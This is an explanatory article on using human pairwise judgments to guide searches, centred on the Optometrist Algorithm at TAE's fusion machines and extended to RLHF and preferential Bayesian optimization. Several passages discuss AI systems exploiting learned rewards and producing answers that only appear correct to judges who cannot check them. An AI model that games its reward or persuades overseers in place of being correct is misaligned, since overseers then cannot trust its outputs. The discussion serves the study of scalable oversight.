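# Human pairwise judgment as a guide to search in physics, design and materials, and what it shows about training AI beyond its overseers' understanding

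## What does it mean to guide a search that nobody can model?

In a search guided by pairwise comparison, an algorithm proposes settings for a system and a person says which of two results is better. The person may be an operator at an experimental machine with hundreds of controls, comparing measurements from two runs a few minutes apart. She cannot predict what a new combination of settings will do, and she has no formula for scoring a run. But she can tell which run went better, and the algorithm uses her answer to decide what to try next. Researchers have run searches like this in fusion, materials science, chemistry and design. AI developers collect the same kind of answer when they train language models on human preferences, and they now ask people to compare some work that those people cannot fully follow.

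The procedure is a loop in which an algorithm proposes a setting, somebody runs the system, a judge compares the result with an earlier one, and the algorithm uses that comparison to choose the next setting. *Achievement of Sustained Net Plasma Heating in a Fusion Experiment* (Baltz, Trask and colleagues, 2017) describes such a loop, built for a plasma device and called the Optometrist Algorithm after the eye test in which a patient looks through two lenses and says which is clearer. The physicists had no adequate model of their plasma, just as the patient knows no optics, but in both cases the answers move the search towards what the judge prefers. Baltz and colleagues describe the target as a hidden utility that the experts may be unable to state. This is usually called latent utility, an unobserved score assumed to underlie the judge's choices. Preferential Bayesian optimization, a more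 elaborate family of methods, fits a probabilistic model of latent utility and uses it to pick each new trial.

### Why ask for comparisons?

For many goals, nobody knows how to write down an objective that a computer could maximize. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot scrambling an egg. The designer would have to express a well-scrambled egg as a function of the robot's sensor readings, and a rough attempt will often produce behaviour that satisfies the function but not the designer. *Sequential Preference-Based Optimization* (Dewancker, Bauer and McCourt, 2018) describes the same difficulty with the comfort of a driverless car. A passenger can say which of two rides was more comfortable, or that they were equivalent, even if no engineer has managed to define comfort as a single number.

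A judge could also score each result separately, but people are not very good at this. *Principled Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) attributes this to a poor sense of absolute magnitude. Scores are also hard to calibrate, since one judge may give 60 to a result that another would give 75, and either may grow stricter over an afternoon.

In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) gave each of seven tasks to 100 people, some of whom entered numbers while the others picked the larger of two items. They then converted the numbers into comparisons so that they could count mistakes the same way for both groups. On the areas of circles, people who compared erred 6% of the time and people who scored erred 18% of the time. The error rates were 17% and 46% for distances between cities, and 40% and 46% for spelling mistakes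 in a text. Scoring was not more accurate on any task, and the people who compared finished sooner on all seven. These results are a little surprising, since anybody who has the scores can sort them to get comparisons. Shah and colleagues infer that people do not compare by first scoring each item in their heads. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) reports a similar result for captions, with annotators working faster and agreeing more when they compared.

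Choosing between two items yields one bit of information, whereas a score from 0 to 100 can carry several, so Shah and colleagues recommend comparisons only where the error per comparison is low enough to make up for the lost information. Some evidence, from AI judges rather than people, also suggests that comparing items side by side can magnify differences that shouldn't matter. *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026) describes an automated judge of recorded speech whose scores hardly changed when a second of silence was added to each end of a clip. When the same judge compared the two versions directly, its preference for the padded clip fell to about 7%.

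### Ignorance of causes and ignorance of quality

"Nobody can model the system" can mean that nobody knows why a setting works (ignorance of causes) or that nobody can tell whether the result is any good (ignorance of quality). One can occur without the other, and most of what laboratory experience can teach about AI training depends on distinguishing them.

The fusion physicists did not understand the causes at work, and Baltz and colleagues remark that they found their best results without prior knowledge of the physics involved. But their instruments let them measure how much energy the plasma held after a run. An optometrist's patient is an even clearer example, because she understands nothing about the lens yet is the final authority on whether the letters look sharp.

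The reverse case is something easy to understand but hard to evaluate, such as the diet "Eat only bison and broccoli", an example from Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. It would take years to find out whether the diet benefits the general population. Similarly, a programmer may be able to explain what each line of a large program does and still not know whether the whole is free of serious faults. *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a talk hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI, makes this point about a language model that writes an entire code base, where subtle bugs would make reliable evaluation very hard for people.

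The same talk relies on the principle that evaluating is easier than generating. This is often true. Wei gives the example of Sudoku, which takes a long time to solve and almost none to check. But he also lists tasks where checking takes about as long as doing, such as adding two 900-digit numbers, and tasks where it takes far longer, such as fact-checking an essay. Similarly, it is easy to write a program that eventually stops, but no general method can decide for every program whether it stops. So one has to ask whether the principle holds for the task the judge is facing.

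When nobody knows how the settings affect the result, the search is mostly slow, because the algorithm has to try many of them. It can also be dangerous, since some combinations may damage the machine, but that damage is visible. It is worse when the judge doesn't know which results are better, because the judge's answers may steer the search in the wrong direction, and more trials would then only take it further that way.

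### What a preference stands for

How much ignorance of quality matters depends on whether the preference is itself the goal. When a photographer adjusts the colours of a picture until she likes it, her preference is the goal, and there is no further fact about the right colours for her to get wrong. She may be inconsistent, and her client may have other tastes, but a colour she likes on reflection is a success. Indoor temperature is roughly similar, and Xu and colleagues treat thermal comfort as a standard use of preferential search. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of two poems about an optimistic goldfish, each by a different chatbot. A reader can prefer one, but neither is correct in the way that an answer about who is president is correct.

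In other searches, the preference stands in for something measurable, such as plasma energy. The physicists still asked a person to judge because no single measurement captured everything they cared about, including the stability of the plasma and the safety of the equipment. But the measurements provide an outcome check, a test of the result that does not depend on the judge's opinion. If the expert had favoured runs that merely looked impressive on the screen, the physicists could have found this out from the energy readings.

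The hard case is a preference that stands in for something the judge cannot check, such as the soundness of a long proof or program. Economists study a similar problem in markets for "credence goods", a term Michael Darby and Edi Karni introduced in 1973 for goods whose quality the buyer may be unable to judge even after buying them. A driver can tell that her car runs after a repair, but not whether the mechanic needed to replace the part. *The economics of credence goods* explains that an expert seller can use the customer's ignorance to defraud her. The comparison applies to an AI system even if it has no intention to defraud, as long as training rewards whatever persuades the judge.

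Which case applies depends more on the available checks than on the subject matter. A judge who reads a long proof in ordinary prose may have to rely on its general plausibility. If somebody rewrites the proof in a language that a computer can verify, there is an outcome check, and the judge's impression matters much less. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) sorts training signals along these lines into human judgments of each case, reusable evaluators that developers build from such judgments, and evidence from elsewhere, such as the observable consequences of an action. Developers already use automatic rules where a computer can check an answer, so human preference will probably remain most important in work without such rules. That work includes both poems and the research tasks that *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) calls "fuzzy" and hard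 to supervise. Relying on preference is fine for poems but worrying for research, where, according to the same paper, better training and better interfaces for judges may not be enough.

### Judges and proposers

The optometrist's patient judges lenses but does not suggest them. When a person judges settings instead of proposing them, the search is limited to what she can recognise as better, which often includes many settings she would not have thought of. Christiano and colleagues used about an hour of human feedback to train a simulated robot to do a backflip, although it was unclear how to write a suitable reward by hand. Their judges watched pairs of clips one or two seconds long and picked the better clip, called them equal, or said that they could not compare them.

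People can do both jobs. Dutta, Kaufman and colleagues (2024), in *Problem Solving Through Human-AI Preference-Based Cooperation*, want experts to edit solutions and help set the goal, and they regard merely answering when prompted as a reduced role. But the distinction is worth keeping, because if an expert also suggested half the settings, a good result is weak evidence about what her comparisons contributed.

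### From choices to scores

To learn from comparisons, an algorithm needs some assumption about how choices relate to latent utility. The most common is the Bradley–Terry model. Write u(A) and u(B) for the latent utilities of two results. The chance that the judge prefers A is then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(u(B) − u(A))).

Suppose u(A) is 2 and u(B) is 1. The judge prefers A with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or about 73%. If the utilities were equal, the probability would be 50%, and if the gap were 3, it would be about 95%. The algorithm reverses this calculation, so if the judge picks A in 73 of 100 comparisons, it estimates a gap of about 1. Chess ratings work the same way, since the gap between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

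The formula uses only the difference between the two utilities, so adding 100 to both changes no prediction. Comparisons alone therefore can't show that a result is good; they show at most that it is better than the alternatives. Lambert notes that, in practice, a judge may choose a wrong answer if the other one is worse.

The formula also implies that mistakes become vanishingly rare as the gap grows, but real judges sometimes press the wrong button even when the choice is obvious. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the judge answers at random, which caps the predicted probability at 95%.

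### The steps of RLHF

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) applies this to AI systems. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the classic version, which OpenAI used for its InstructGPT models with a team of 40 contractors.

Training begins with demonstrations. Contractors write good answers to prompts, about 13,000 in this case, and the developers train a language model to imitate those answers. The contractors are proposers at this stage. The closest parallel in the laboratory is choosing a reasonable setting from which to start the search.

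Next, the model produces several answers to the same prompt and contractors rank them, making the same kind of comparison an optometrist asks a patient to make. The developers use these rankings, here for about 33,000 prompts, to fit a reward model, a second network that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. They adjust it until the differences between its numbers predict the contractors' choices through the Bradley–Terry formula. The model of latent utility in preferential Bayesian optimization is a counterpart to the reward model, but the Optometrist Algorithm has none because an expert looked at every new run.

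In the last step, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the language model towards answers that score higher. This runs the proposing and judging part of the loop very quickly, with the reward model as the judge. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model because training may otherwise end in nonsense that the reward model rates highly. A laboratory search does something roughly similar when it limits how far each new setting may be from the last accepted one.

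Developers can then gather comparisons of the new model's answers and repeat the process. Ouyang and colleagues did some of this, but most of their comparisons came from models that had not yet gone through the last step. Christiano and colleagues kept asking for comparisons during training and found that this stopped the system from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward. Their judges gave feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions with its environment, while the expert at the fusion machine saw every result that counted.

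### Noise, bias and drift

Judges make different kinds of errors, which need different remedies. Noise is variation in judgments that averages out over repeated comparisons. If a judge picks the better of two results 73% of the time and her errors are independent, the majority of three judgments is right about 82% of the time, and adding more judgments makes the majority more accurate.

Bias is a systematic gap between what the judge prefers and what is good, and repeating the comparisons does not remove it. If judges favour long answers whether or not the length helps, a thousand comparisons will only confirm that preference, and the Bradley–Terry model will assign higher utility to longer answers. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data has high noise and low bias, while preference data from AI judges has low noise and high bias. That seems plausible where people can follow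 what they are comparing. Where they cannot, *Deep Learning for Physicists* warns that they may rate a correct answer very poorly, and *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) warns of the opposite mistake, in which feedback rewards behaviour that only appears correct. Hiring more judges of the same kind would not remove either bias. Researchers call the general problem of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors scalable oversight.

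Drift is a change during the search in the judge's standards, the goal, or the system itself. The electrodes of a plasma machine wear down, so the same settings may give a different result a few days later. A person who has labelled answers for hours may start to want something different from them. Dutta and colleagues point out that in complex expert problems the exact goal is often unsettled at the start, and people work it out along the way. Such a change can be an improvement, but it still causes trouble for an algorithm that pools old comparisons with new ones, because the judge made the old ones with a different goal in mind.

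## How did physicists' either-or choices find a new plasma regime?

In September 2015, engineers from Google and physicists at Tri Alpha Energy, a fusion company in southern California now called TAE Technologies, used the Optometrist Algorithm on a machine called C-2U. The machine made plasma, a gas so hot that electrons have come loose from its atoms, and the aim was to keep it hot. Each attempt, or shot, lasted ten milliseconds at most. C-2U formed two spinning clouds of plasma, drove them together at over 600,000 miles per hour, and heated the merged cloud with beams of fast hydrogen atoms. The merged cloud was a field-reversed configuration, in which currents inside the plasma produce part of the magnetic field that holds it together.

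C-2U could fire about once every eight minutes, so an eight-hour shift yielded up to 60 shots. It had more than a thousand adjustable settings. Changing each of a thousand settings once, with the others held fixed, would take about 17 full shifts and wouldn't show how the settings interact.

### Why nobody could write the objective

The physicists could not get around this by simulating the machine. Ted Baltz, a Google engineer and the first author of the 2017 paper, explains why in his blog post *So there I was, firing a megawatt plasma collider at work* (Baltz, 2017). The simpler simulations treat plasma as a fluid, an approximation that fails for this plasma. The alternative is to track at least some of its trillion or more particles, which even Google's computers could not do.

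An automatic search on the real machine would still need something to maximize. According to Baltz, Tri Alpha had some of the world's best plasma physicists, but they did not agree on what "good" plasma is. *Another Step Towards Breakeven Fusion* (Baltz, 2021) later gave the example of a much denser but slightly colder plasma, which may count as the better result because it may lead to improvements in later shots. A formula that scored each shot by its temperature would rank that plasma lower.

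The machine also kept changing. Impurities in the vacuum and wear on the electrodes affected every shot, and the physicists sometimes altered the hardware or their procedures on purpose. These changes moved the boundary of safe operation, which nobody knew exactly to begin with. A complete objective would have needed a term for the risk of breaking a machine worth more than $100 million, and nobody could write that term either. The team settled on the looser aim of finding plasma behaviour that an expert considered interesting, without damaging the equipment.

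### From a thousand settings to about twenty

Random changes to a thousand settings at once would mostly produce bad plasma. Baltz and colleagues therefore grouped related settings and controlled each group with one or two numbers, which they called meta-parameters. For example, C-2U accelerated its plasma with a row of 17 fast magnetic coils on each side, each with its own firing time. A single meta-parameter stretched or shrank the whole sequence, so coils firing at 0, 2 and 4 microseconds would fire at 0, 1.9 and 3.8 instead.

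In this way Baltz and colleagues reduced 145 settings to 29 meta-parameters, or to 23 when the two ends of the machine had the same values. Most of the reduction came from replacing 80 timings with 4 meta-parameters and 34 voltages with another 4. The physicists kept the 7 power supplies for the main magnets separate because they saw no way to combine them. Most runs used about 20 meta-parameters, and the team thought it would take at least about 15 to describe the machine.

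This reduction was an important human contribution, made before anybody compared two shots. The search could only find plasmas that the chosen groups of settings allowed. If a better plasma had required the third coil to fire late while its neighbours fired early, no combination of the meta-parameters that stretch and shift the sequence would have produced it.

### A random step and a choice

Each day began with a repeat of a few recent shots, always fewer than ten. The operator picked the best as the reference, and the algorithm then proposed a random step away from it. For each meta-parameter, the rule was

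new value = reference value × (1 + η × g),

where g is a random number and η is a step size common to all of them. Suppose η is 0.05 and the random number for some voltage is 1.2. The new voltage is then 6% above the reference. Because the changes are relative, the same rule works for volts, microseconds and gas pressures.

Baltz and colleagues drew the random numbers from a multivariate Student-t distribution, which resembles the familiar bell curve but produces very large values more often. How much more often depends on a number called the degrees of freedom, which they set equal to the number of meta-parameters as a compromise. With 20 meta-parameters, about one step in a hundred is at least 1.7 times as long as the median step, compared with about 1.4 times under a bell curve. So the search mostly stayed near settings that worked but occasionally jumped further in case there were better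 ones. Baltz and colleagues add that people tend to avoid the edges of a machine's operating range, where the best settings may lie, and that random steps counteract this habit.

After the shot, a human expert looked at a panel of measurements showing how the plasma had formed, how long it had held its energy and particles, and how stable it had been. The expert then judged the shot better than the reference, worse, or "about the same", which the team defined as having an even chance of matching the reference on a second try. This definition is useful because a shot can disappoint for reasons unrelated to its settings, and the expert may recognise a partial success.

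If the new shot was better or about the same, it became the reference. Otherwise the old reference stayed. Accepting ties lets the search move to settings that are equal or even slightly worse, so it is less likely to get stuck at one that is better only than those close to it. Baltz and colleagues compare this with the Metropolis–Hastings method in statistics, which sometimes accepts a worse step on purpose. The comparison is loose, because Metropolis–Hastings computes the chance of accepting a worse step from a known function, whereas here it depends on what the expert regards as a tie. A run of ties, each a little worse than the one before, could also lead the search away from a good setting without any single choice looking wrong. The team had some protection against this because it repeated a few of the best shots from one day at the start of the next.

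### Why about one step in three succeeds

Steps that are too small nearly always give a similar plasma, and the search goes nowhere. Steps that are too large nearly always spoil it. The algorithm therefore adjusted the step size according to how often the expert accepted the proposals. It set

η = A × exp(γ),

where A is a fixed baseline and γ starts at zero. After a success, γ rises by α, and after a failure it falls by β.

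Let p be the share of proposals that succeed. The average change in γ per shot is then pα − (1 − p)β. If this is positive, the steps grow, which makes success rarer, and if it is negative, the steps shrink, which makes success more common. The step size settles where the two terms cancel, so that

p = β / (α + β).

Baltz and colleagues chose β = 0.5α, which gives p = 0.5α / 1.5α, or one third. If α is 0.2 and β is 0.1, for example, a success lengthens the next step by about 22% and a failure shortens it by about 10%, so one success and two failures leave the step size unchanged. A standard result for Monte Carlo methods puts the best acceptance rate at 23.4%, which would require β to be about 0.31α.

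It is unclear whether ties counted towards γ. The equation for γ counts a success when the expert "prefers" the new shot, but the expert could also accept a shot by calling it a tie. If ties did not count, one third was the target for clear wins only, and the expert accepted more than a third of the proposals overall.

### Keeping pace with the machine, and keeping it intact

Shots were eight minutes apart, and the first analysis of the data took several minutes, which left two or three to work out a new proposal and enter it into the control system. The team avoided the rush by preparing proposals in advance as a decision tree. Each shot in the tree had two successors, one for each way the expert might decide. The tree was nine levels deep, so the team loaded about 512 (2⁹) shots, of which the machine would fire only nine. Nine shots take 72 minutes, so the team stayed more than an hour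 ahead.

The tree had only two branches after each shot, so a tie had to share a branch with either "better" or "worse". It presumably counted as a success, since the new shot became the reference after a tie. The team also tried trees with more branches, which required more than a yes or no from the expert, and found no additional benefit. This suggests that finer judgments would not have sped up this search.

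The expert could also reject a shot with excellent plasma if its settings seemed likely to damage the machine. Baltz gives the example of an operator who is delighted by a shot but does not want to repeat it because the electrode current was far too high. However, many settings changed at once, and Baltz and colleagues acknowledge that the team might discover a dangerous combination only when the machine fired it. The expert's choice kept the search from settling in a dangerous region or going further into it, but could not stop the search from entering one. To prevent that, the team had to rely on starting from known settings and keeping most steps short.

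### What the campaign found

The team used the algorithm on seven days of the three-and-a-half-week campaign. They fired 150 shots with it, roughly 21 a day on those days, which is well below the machine's maximum. They fired about 40 more to choose the daily references.

Before the campaign, C-2U's plasma stayed stable for a few milliseconds while its ions, the charged atoms that make up most of its mass, gradually cooled. According to Baltz and colleagues, the ions in the best shot, number 46366, had an average temperature of 680 electronvolts (about 7.9 million degrees Celsius) after 1.5 milliseconds, compared with 370 electronvolts (about 4.3 million degrees) in a typical shot. The ions in shot 46366 kept heating up, reaching about 1,000 electronvolts (about 11.6 million degrees) by 3 milliseconds, whereas in typical shots their temperature hardly rose.

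The plasma's total energy also rose. Typical shots lost energy at a net rate of 0.6 to 1 megawatt, but shot 46366 gained it at more than 0.1 megawatt over its best millisecond. Baltz puts the period of net heating at about 2 milliseconds. For the first time, the beams added more heat than the plasma lost. This is still a long way from a working fusion reactor, which has to release more energy from fusion than it takes to run.

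The temperatures make the improvement look larger than it was, because the plasma in shot 46366 was also about 30% less dense. Density times the combined temperature of ions and electrons, a measure of pressure, was only about 18% higher in the record shot than in the typical one at 1.5 milliseconds. The stronger evidence for a new regime is that the energy of the record shot's plasma was still rising.

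The comparison also calls for caution because shot 46366 was the best of many, while the typical shot was the median of more than 1,800. The best of 150 noisy shots would beat the median even if the search had achieved nothing. The repeats are therefore better evidence than the record. On the same day, the team repeated the shot once and took one further step from it, and the energy rose both times. Three days later, two more repeats showed the same behaviour, and one of them matched the original in reaching the campaign's highest temperatures. The team had also seen the first signs of the effect in shot 46226, three days before the record, and reproduced that shot's behaviour more than ten times. A lucky shot would not repeat so well, so the regime was almost certainly real.

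But the regime does not seem to have become the machine's normal state. Baltz and colleagues chose shot 47778 as typical, and its number suggests that it came well after the record. Its ions were at the old temperature. The team had to move on to other objectives after the campaign, which may be why later shots looked ordinary again.

### Did the energy loss fall by half?

In the abstract and introduction, Baltz and colleagues describe a cut in the energy loss rate of more than 50%, or a factor of two. Their results section gives a smaller figure for the plasma as a whole. They write the energy balance as

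dE/dt = (v_heat − v_loss) × E,

where E is the energy in the plasma and the two rates are the fractions of it gained and lost per second. The typical loss rate was about 1,250 per second, so that an unheated plasma would lose about 63% of its energy in 0.8 milliseconds. In the record shots the rate was 1,000 per second or a little less, which is a fall of about a fifth. What halved was heat conduction by electrons, from 2,400 to 1,200 per second.

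These figures are consistent once one allows for how little of the energy the electrons held. The ions were about four times as hot as the electrons, so the electrons had about a fifth of the total. In a typical shot, ions lost energy at 700 per second and electrons at 3,500, which gives an overall rate of

0.8 × 700 + 0.2 × 3,500 = 1,260 per second.

If electron conduction falls by 1,200, the electrons' rate becomes 2,300, and the overall rate is

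0.8 × 700 + 0.2 × 2,300 = 1,020 per second.

So halving electron conduction would reduce the total heat loss by about a fifth, which is what the physicists observed. The twofold figure applies only to electron conduction, not to the total loss. The smaller reduction was still enough to produce net heating because the beams, which the team had left at their standard settings, already replaced most of the heat that a typical plasma lost.

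Baltz and colleagues reached the conclusion about electrons by elimination. Losses from escaping particles and from radiation had not changed, and conduction by ions was too small to matter, which left conduction by electrons. This does not explain why the electrons conducted less energy away. Physicists already knew that hotter electrons kept their energy for longer in these machines. *Achievement of Field-Reversed Configuration Plasma Sustainment via 10 MW Neutral-Beam Injection*, an overview of results from C-2U, reports that the time electrons keep their energy is roughly proportional to their temperature to the power of 1.6. The electrons in the record shot were at 125 electronvolts instead of 110, so this trend predicts an improvement of about 23%. Their loss rate fell from 3,500 to 2,300, an improvement of about 52%, so the known trend probably explains less than half of it.

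### A result outside the original aim

At the start of the campaign, the team was trying to keep the plasma stable for longer, not to produce net heating, and the physicists ignored the temperature of the ions. During the search, the operator noticed that the total energy rose briefly in some shots. The team then changed its aim and tried to strengthen this effect, which led to shot 46366.

The change required no new programming. The algorithm stored a reference shot and a step size. It had no fitted model of what the expert wanted, so the operator could start judging by a different standard. An algorithm that learned from all earlier choices would have kept favouring stability for a while.

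Baltz regards this as a classic case of people and computers doing better together than either could alone. People didn't necessarily expect the beams to raise the energy of the plasma on C-2U, so it would have been difficult to write that into an objective. He adds that people who write an objective often find that its results aren't what they meant, add another term and try again. An expert who judges each shot directly can avoid these revisions.

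This is a good argument for having an expert watch the search, but a weaker one for having the expert make every comparison. Once the team knew it wanted rising energy, a computer could have calculated the rise from the same instruments. Baltz and colleagues did this for more than 1,800 shots to show how unusual the record was. They also built models of objective metrics from the data they had gathered. A physicist supervising an automatic search for stability might have noticed the same brief rises and changed the objective. Recognising that an unexpected measurement mattered was the human contribution that would be hardest to replace.

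### What the judge could and could not see

C-2U had over a thousand channels of physics measurements, and the operator could consult all those displayed after each shot. The energy readings served as a check on the outcome. The team could also repeat a shot with the same settings, which helped them tell whether a good result came from the settings or from the machine's condition at the time.

The operator could not see why a setting worked. The measurements on the panel did not explain why electrons were conducting less heat, and the physicists did not know that electrons were responsible until they analysed the shots. The quality of a shot was easier to judge. The experts disagreed about how much weight to give each measurement, but they could agree that a plasma that gained energy was better than the earlier ones, which had all lost it.

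The evidence is much weaker on how much the human choices contributed. In every run that Baltz and colleagues report, a person chose between the shots. For comparison, they could have let a computer accept whichever shot had more energy, accepted a third of the shots at random, or given the physicists 150 shots to tune by hand. Without such a control, the campaign shows that the whole arrangement found the regime, including the meta-parameters, the random steps and the daily repeats, but not what the comparisons added. Claims about speed lack a control too. Michl Binderbauer, president of Tri Alpha Energy, said in a company press release that results like this might take years without advanced computation. That may be true, but nobody measured how long the work would have taken without it.

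### The successor machine

By 2017, Tri Alpha had replaced C-2U with a more powerful machine, C-2W. The team kept the algorithm but changed how it chose new trials. The original compared each shot only with the current reference and made no use of earlier comparisons. *Overview of C-2W* (Gota, Binderbauer and colleagues, 2021) describes a new version that also uses earlier choices. It treats each shot as a direction of movement among the meta-parameters, labelled "better" or "worse", and fits a logistic regression that predicts the label from the direction. In effect, this is the Bradley–Terry model with a latent utility that is linear in the settings. The algorithm then makes steps in the preferred direction more likely, while keeping some randomness.

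Gota and colleagues illustrate this with a run of 28 shots and four meta-parameters, which controlled magnetic fields near the ends of the plasma. The aim was to raise the electron temperature without reducing the plasma's total thermal energy, summed over the shot. The temperature more than doubled, while that total stayed almost the same. After about 20 shots, the fitted direction stopped predicting the expert's choices, which indicated that the search had gone as far as it could with those four meta-parameters. A computer could have pursued a similar goal alone, although the expert also considered other criteria.

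The most important result on C-2W concerned the coils that form the plasma. There were again 17 on each side, and timing differences of tens of nanoseconds mattered. Over three days, the search found a firing pattern that differed from an evenly spaced sequence by only 2% to 3%. The physicists then spent a day tuning the magnets, gas injection and electrodes by hand. When they added the new timings to these settings, the plasma lasted 200% to 300% longer on the second shot. Baltz reports a slightly smaller increase, saying the new timings almost tripled the plasma's lifetime when first applied, and doesn't mention the day of manual tuning. The new timings probably contributed a lot, since the jump came so soon after they were added, but the manual adjustments may have been just as necessary.

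The algorithm then became a routine tool. *The Optimization of the C-2W Experimental Device for Energetic, Long-Lived Plasma*, a conference abstract by Roche, Gota and colleagues, calls it integral to bringing C-2W up to its design performance. The team later used it to reshape the magnetic field during a shot, so that the plasma grew longer and stored more energy. *Enhanced Plasma Performance in C-2W Advanced Beam-Driven Field-Reversed Configuration Experiments*, by Gota, Smirnov and colleagues, reports total energies more than 50% higher than in an earlier campaign at similar electrode settings, after work on both the magnetic field and the beams. These reports all come from people at TAE and Google, and Google owns stock in TAE. They are good evidence that physicists who could have dropped the method found it worth keeping, which gives some support for its usefulness even without a control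 run.

Later work provides less evidence about the 2015 regime. Baltz describes the long-lived plasmas on C-2W as a marked improvement over that regime. Gota and colleagues show that C-2W plasmas grow hotter during shots of up to 30 milliseconds, so net heating is no longer rare. But C-2W has up to twice the beam power and many other improvements, so its success does not show whether electron conduction fell for the same reason as in shot 46366. For their comparison with C-2U, Gota and colleagues also chose a different shot, notable for how long its plasma lasted.

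Some of the settings the algorithm found are now obsolete. In 2025, Gota, Binderbauer and colleagues reported in *Breakthrough in Field-Reversed Configuration Formation and Sustainment* that they could now create the field-reversed configuration without colliding two clouds of plasma. The beams drive a current in a seed plasma already in the central vessel, and the configuration forms over about 10 milliseconds. TAE has removed the formation sections from the machine, along with the coils whose timings had taken three days to find.

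## How does an algorithm learn from comparisons, and how much noise can it bear?

The Optometrist Algorithm did not use earlier comparisons. Its successor on C-2W fitted a linear latent utility, so it could estimate which direction to change the settings but not which settings were best. Preferential Bayesian optimization fits a curved latent utility to all the comparisons so far and estimates how uncertain the fit is at each setting. It therefore learns more from each comparison, as long as the judge behaves roughly as the method assumes.

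### A probability for every curve

Suppose a photographer adjusts the warmth of a picture's colours with a dial marked from 0 to 10. Nobody knows her latent utility at any mark. The usual model, a Gaussian process, treats these unknown utilities as random numbers that follow bell curves, here with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. If the numbers were independent, her opinion of mark 4 would reveal nothing about mark 5, and she would have to look at every mark. A Gaussian process therefore makes the utilities of nearby marks correlated. A formula called the kernel sets how quickly the correlation fades with distance. A common choice is

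correlation = exp(−d² / (2ℓ²)),

where d is the distance between two marks and ℓ is a length scale. With ℓ = 2, the correlation is 0.88 for neighbouring marks, 0.61 for marks two apart and 0.14 for marks four apart. In effect, the model assigns a probability to every possible curve of utility against warmth, and smooth curves get more of it than jagged ones.

To learn from a choice, the algorithm needs the choice's likelihood, the probability that the judge would make it if a given curve were the true one. *qEUBO* (Astudillo, Lin and colleagues, 2023) calculates this with the Bradley–Terry formula and an adjustable noise level. *Preferential Bayesian Optimization with Crash Feedback* (Menn, Stenger and Trimpe, 2026) adds bell-shaped noise to each utility and assumes that the judge picks the option with the higher noisy value. The two models behave similarly. If the noise in the difference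 has a standard deviation of about 1.6, a utility gap of 1 in either model gives the better option a 73% chance of being chosen.

The algorithm then uses Bayes' rule to multiply the prior probability of each curve by the likelihood of the choices so far, so curves that make those choices probable gain weight. The resulting distribution is no longer exactly Gaussian, and most methods approximate it with a Gaussian that is easier to compute with.

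Finally, the algorithm needs a rule for picking the next pair. One such rule is the expected utility of the best option, which *Preference Exploration for Efficient Bayesian Optimization with Multiple Outcomes* (2022) introduced and Astudillo and colleagues extended to larger sets under the name qEUBO. For a pair, it selects the A and B with the highest value of

E[max(f(A), f(B))],

where f is the latent utility and the average runs over all curves, weighted by their current probability.

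### Three comparisons on a dial

Suppose the photographer first compares marks 4 and 8 and prefers 4. With the noise described above, the estimated utility of 4 rises to 0.9 and that of 8 falls to −0.9. The estimate for 3 also rises to 0.9 because its utility is correlated with that of 4, while the estimate for 6 stays at 0 because 6 is equally close to 4 and 8.

The algorithm next shows her marks 0 and 4. The better of the two has an expected utility of 1.57, the highest for any pair, because 0 is almost unexplored and could turn out to be very good. Marks 3 and 4 now have the highest individual estimates, but their utilities are so closely linked that the better one will hardly beat the other, and its expected utility is only 1.27. She prefers 4 to 0. The estimates are now symmetric around 4, and the rule selects 3 and 5, one on each side of the peak, of which she prefers 5.

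| Estimated utility at mark | 0 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After 4 beats 8 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.0 | −0.9 |
| After 4 beats 0 | −0.6 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.5 | −0.6 |
| After 5 beats 3 | −0.9 | 0.7 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.2 | −0.4 |

After three answers the best estimate is 5, although she never compared 5 with 4. Under the model, the probability that 5 is better than 4 is only about 60%.

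In the second comparison, the judge compared a new option with the current favourite. Some older methods lose the advantage of such comparisons because they stop showing the favourite once its utility is well established. They borrow a rule called expected improvement from ordinary Bayesian optimization, where measuring a well-known setting again adds little. Astudillo and colleagues prove that such a search can permanently stop improving, whereas under qEUBO the expected shortfall shrinks faster than 1/n after n questions, at least for a finite set of options. In their simulations, qEUBO beat its rivals on five of six problems when the judge saw pairs, and it needed fewer questions when the judge chose among four options. But the simulated judges made errors of the kind that the algorithm assumed, so these results are better evidence about the rule than about how well it works with people.

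If the judge never errs, qEUBO chooses the best possible question when only one remains. If she errs as the Bradley–Terry model predicts, a qEUBO question comparing two options loses at most about 0.28 units of utility relative to asking an error-free judge the best question. That loss is small when the options differ by several units, but the bound guarantees little when they differ by 0.1.

The same framework can also learn from failures. Menn, Stenger and Trimpe let a person flag a robot's run as a crash, and the algorithm records that run as worse than every successful one. In simulations this reduced crashes by 63%. Flagging a crash also lowers the algorithm's estimates for similar settings, whereas on C-2U the search only returned to its old reference when the expert rejected a dangerous shot.

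### Noise near the top of the hill

If p is the chance that a single vote is right, the number of independent votes that makes the majority right 95% of the time is roughly

2.7 × p(1 − p) / (p − ½)².

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a utility gap of 1 gives p = 73%, and about 10 votes are enough. A gap of 0.1 gives p = 52.5%, and about 1,080 votes are needed. So a gap ten times smaller takes about a hundred times as many votes. If each vote required a fresh shot on C-2U, 1,080 votes would have filled 18 shifts.

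As a search nears the best setting, the options it compares differ less in utility, because most utility curves are nearly flat at the top. Suppose utility falls by a quarter of the squared distance from the best setting. Telling the best setting from one 2 marks away then takes about 10 votes. At 1 mark it takes about 170, and at half a mark about 2,770.

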